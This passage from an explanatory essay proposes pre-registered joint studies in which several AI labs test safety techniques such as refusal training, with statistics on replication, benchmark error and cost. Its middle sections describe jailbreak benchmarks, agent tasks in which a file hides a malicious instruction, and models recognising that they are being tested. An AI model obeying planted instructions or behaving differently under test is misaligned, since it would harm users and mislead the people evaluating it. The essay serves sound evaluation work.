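All five trials used the same make of monitor, and partway through, researchers found a fault in its calibration software. Three trials switched to corrected software. With the original software, the risk of death was 6% higher at the lower target, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the corrected software, it was 38% higher. Because the trials shared a faulty instrument, all five could have agreed with one another and still understated the danger.

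### Do planned studies give smaller effects?

Psychologists have compared the two approaches directly. In a multi-lab replication, many labs repeat one experiment under a shared plan and combine their data, whatever the result. *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2019) matched these replications with meta-analyses of the same effects. The final version, published in 2020, covered 15 effects, and the meta-analyses' estimates were on average about three times as large as the replications'. If the same were true in AI safety, the illustrative average of −0.25 would shrink to about −0.08, an 8% reduction in the odds of harmful compliance instead of 22%. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for safety techniques.

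Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022) reply in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* that the meta-analyses were still informative. Effects that looked larger in the meta-analyses also tended to be larger in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72.

Lewis and colleagues also doubt that publication bias explains the whole gap. In 13 of the meta-analyses, they discarded every statistically significant result in the expected direction, as if such results appeared only because of selective publication. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17 standard deviations, but in eight of the 13 the remaining studies still gave a larger estimate than the replication. This test assumes that publication depends only on whether a result is significant, so it would be less reassuring in AI safety, where labs may publish their best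 run whether or not it is significant.

The replications may also have differed from the original studies. One experiment tested whether imagining a meeting with someone from another group makes people more willing to meet members of that group. In the original study, non-Muslim British students imagined meeting British Muslims. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites across nine countries also used Muslims as the other group, although attitudes to Muslims probably varied between countries. The separate studies in the meta-analysis used groups chosen to suit local conditions.

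Small differences in design can also change the size of an effect. Lewis and Frank repeated an experiment on how people learn categories and found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 1.49 in the original. They then removed minor differences between the two designs, and the last of four further replications found 0.71.

A shared recipe for refusal training could have the same problem if its settings suited one lab's model and barely affected another's. Labs could instead agree on a tuning budget, such as 20 trial runs each, and choose their own settings within it. The result would show what the technique achieves when each lab puts similar effort into fitting it to its own model.

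### The same design for AI labs

Four labs could test refusal training together as follows:

1. The labs register the technique, the baseline, the tuning budget, both outcomes, the judge and the analysis plan.
2. Each lab trains its own model, using only practice prompts to choose the settings.
3. Each lab freezes one version with the training and one without, and gives a neutral analyst access to both under the labels A and B.
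4. The analyst sends both versions new prompts that no lab has seen and records every prompt, answer and score.
5. People check a sample of the judge's scores for each version of each model.
6. The analyst publishes every lab's result and names any lab that withdrew.

All four results would measure the same quantity, so reviewers would not have to convert between attempt limits or definitions of harm. A lab could still try many versions in private, but it would have to choose one before the test. In the earlier example of ten versions of refusal training, the best looked 0.27 better than the average version, and 0.18 of that was luck. On new prompts, it would on average show only its real advantage of 0.09.

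Sharing results for each prompt would also make the estimate more precise. In the 220-prompt test, the plain model gave 88 harmful answers and the trained one gave 75. The standard error of 0.20 treats these as independent samples, although both versions answered the same prompts. Suppose the records show this pattern:

| | Trained model's answer harmful | Trained model's answer harmless |
|---|---|---|
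| Plain model's answer harmful | 65 | 23 |
| Plain model's answer harmless | 10 | 122 |

An unusually provocative set of prompts would raise both rates, so much of that chance error cancels when the rates are compared. The standard error falls to 0.11, and the 95% interval narrows from (−0.64, 0.14) to (−0.47, −0.03). The new interval excludes zero, so the same answers now show an effect. Reviewers could not make this calculation from a report that gives only the totals of 88 and 75.

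### Few labs and one benchmark

More prompts cannot make up for having few labs. Suppose each of the four labs tested enough prompts to almost eliminate chance error, and the true effects averaged −0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The 95% interval for the average effect across labs in general would still run from −0.57 to 0.07, and the prediction interval for a fifth lab's model from −0.96 to 0.46. If the four models were similar, even these intervals would be too narrow for a different kind of model.

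The labs that join may also be unusual, because a lab that privately doubts the technique may decline to take part. Seidler and colleagues advise reviewers to keep track of researchers who decline and to consider their published results alongside the joint ones. New prompts also don't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

Joint planning can increase the error from flawed benchmarks. Separate studies often use different benchmarks, whose flaws may partly cancel when the results are pooled. Suppose each benchmark overstates or understates the technique's effect by an independent amount, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging over six benchmarks would cut the typical error to about 0.04, but a joint study on a single benchmark would keep the full 0.10. The oxygen trials had a similar weakness because they all depended on one make of monitor.

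The labs could reduce this risk by having two or three independent teams write the prompts. The analyst could then give each lab a different random sample, which would also make the labs' chance errors less correlated and the pooled estimate more precise. But differences between the labs' results would then partly reflect which prompts each lab received. Having every lab also use a small shared set of prompts would help the analyst separate the effect of the prompts from other differences between labs.

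A living review would also need new prompts for every round, because a company can keep any prompt that someone sends to its model.

### What companies and governments have tried

No group of labs seems to have tested a safety technique in this way, but several joint efforts have used parts of the design. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some of the safeguards around their models so that the tests could run. OpenAI says it was not trying to make exact comparisons, since each company knew its own models better and made few changes to its tests.

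One of OpenAI's tests shows why prompts should not come from attacks on only one participant's model. OpenAI took conversations that human testers had developed by looking for weaknesses in particular models and replayed them unchanged against other models. The Claude models did well, which OpenAI says was to be expected because the conversations targeted its own models. The test may have missed weaknesses in Claude. The exercise also compared finished models that differed in many ways, so it could not isolate the effect of any technique.

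Government institutes have come closer to a common protocol. An international network of AI safety institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, which Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes as a proof of concept. A second exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

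The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes assembled 158 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information and translated them from English into eight languages. Singapore's institute ran the tests on two models. Two other models judged the results, and people then checked them. The institutes wrote simulated tools with fixed responses, because a language model simulating a tool might have responded differently each time.

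A study of a safety technique would need to change two parts of this design. The human annotators could see the judges' verdicts, which may have influenced them, so the measured disagreement could understate the judges' errors. The pass rate also combined harm with lost usefulness. In some tasks, a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, and the agent failed if it either obeyed the instruction or refused the user's harmless request. If a technique cut the number of obeyed instructions from 20 to 10 in 100 tasks but raised refusals from 5 to 15, the pass rate would stay at 75% and the technique would seem to have no effect.

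Seah and colleagues say the exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, not to measure the models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) that the network now has ten members and finished its first guide to best practice in July 2026.

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has useful rules for standardising tests and protecting dangerous material. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave every model the same harmful requests, first unaltered and then rewritten as jailbreaks. They calibrated a panel of judge models against human ratings. A joint study could run the same procedure on each model with and without a safety technique.

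Maple and colleagues withhold the exact attack prompts and code, partly to make it harder for developers to fit their models to the test. They keep the underlying evidence so that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine it. They consulted companies and others before deciding what to publish. In a joint study, companies should be able to use this consultation to point out dangerous details but not to block an unfavourable result.

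### Cost and secrecy

Testing would take fairly little work. If the true effect were −0.08 for every model, four labs would need about 3,600 prompts each for a 90% chance of detecting it. If they shared results for each prompt and the answers overlapped as in the example above, about 1,100 each would be enough. Checking the judge would take longer. If two people each checked 200 answers from each of the eight model versions, at three minutes per answer, they would need 160 hours in total.

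Training would probably cost much more, especially if a lab had to retrain a frontier model just for the study. Labs could start with output filters or smaller models, though the results would be less informative about refusal training on the largest models.

Negotiation also takes time. The oxygen researchers formed their group in 2003, expected results by 2014 and published them in 2018. AI tests are much faster than trials that follow infants for two years, but if legal talks took a year, the models the labs planned to test could be replaced before the talks ended. A standing agreement would let labs reuse its terms for each new study.

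Seidler and colleagues describe agreements that AI labs could adapt. One sets out what each team will contribute and how it can use the results, another protects confidential information before publication, and a third covers the secure transfer of individual records. AI companies would also want to protect unreleased models and harmful answers. A lab that refused to share its models' answers could give the analyst just the four counts in the table above, which are enough for the more precise calculation. But the analyst could not rescore the answers or look for prompts that were not really harmful.

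Competition law is another concern because it restricts agreements between rival companies and the exchange of commercially sensitive information. A joint safety test is very different from fixing prices, but labs could run legal risks if they discussed release dates or costs, or agreed not to sell a product. They could reduce these risks by sending data only to the analyst, discussing only the study, and leaving each company free to decide how to use the results. They would still need legal advice in each country involved.

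### Who could be the neutral analyst?

Seidler and colleagues suggest keeping data collection and analysis independent of the researchers who ran the trials, even though they help plan the study. Three kinds of organisation could take on that work for AI.

| Organisation | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Government safety institute | Experience of joint testing | Its government may want domestic companies to do well |
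| Benchmark organisation such as MLCommons | Existing prompts, judges and rules for auditors | AI companies often take part in its work |
| University trials unit | Experience of analysing trials independently | It may lack access to models or depend on company funding |

MLCommons has a practical difficulty because contributors to its benchmark paper include employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Dividing the work would help. A benchmark organisation could supply the prompts, an institute could run them, and a university could analyse the results without knowing which version of each model received the training.

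### Adding planned studies to an existing review

Reviewers can still use older studies when new ones are planned together. In a nested prospective meta-analysis, they combine finished studies with planned ones and also analyse the planned ones separately. Inviting researchers to join can also uncover unpublished results. A project on when to clamp the umbilical cord of preterm infants obtained patient records from several completed trials that had never been published.

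Seidler and colleagues suggest that the main analysis could include both old and new studies, with an analysis of the planned studies alone as a check. For safety techniques, there is a good argument for doing the reverse. Suppose four labs jointly test 1,100 prompts each, share their results for each prompt, and find an average effect of −0.08. Adding the twelve older reports, which averaged −0.25, would change the average to −0.11 under a fixed-effect model. Under a random-effects model with τ = 0.10, it would be −0.15, because the older reports would get 43% of the weight instead of 16%. If those reports are the best of many undisclosed runs, the joint study alone gives the better estimate. The protocol should therefore make the planned studies the main analysis before anyone knows how far the two sets of results differ.
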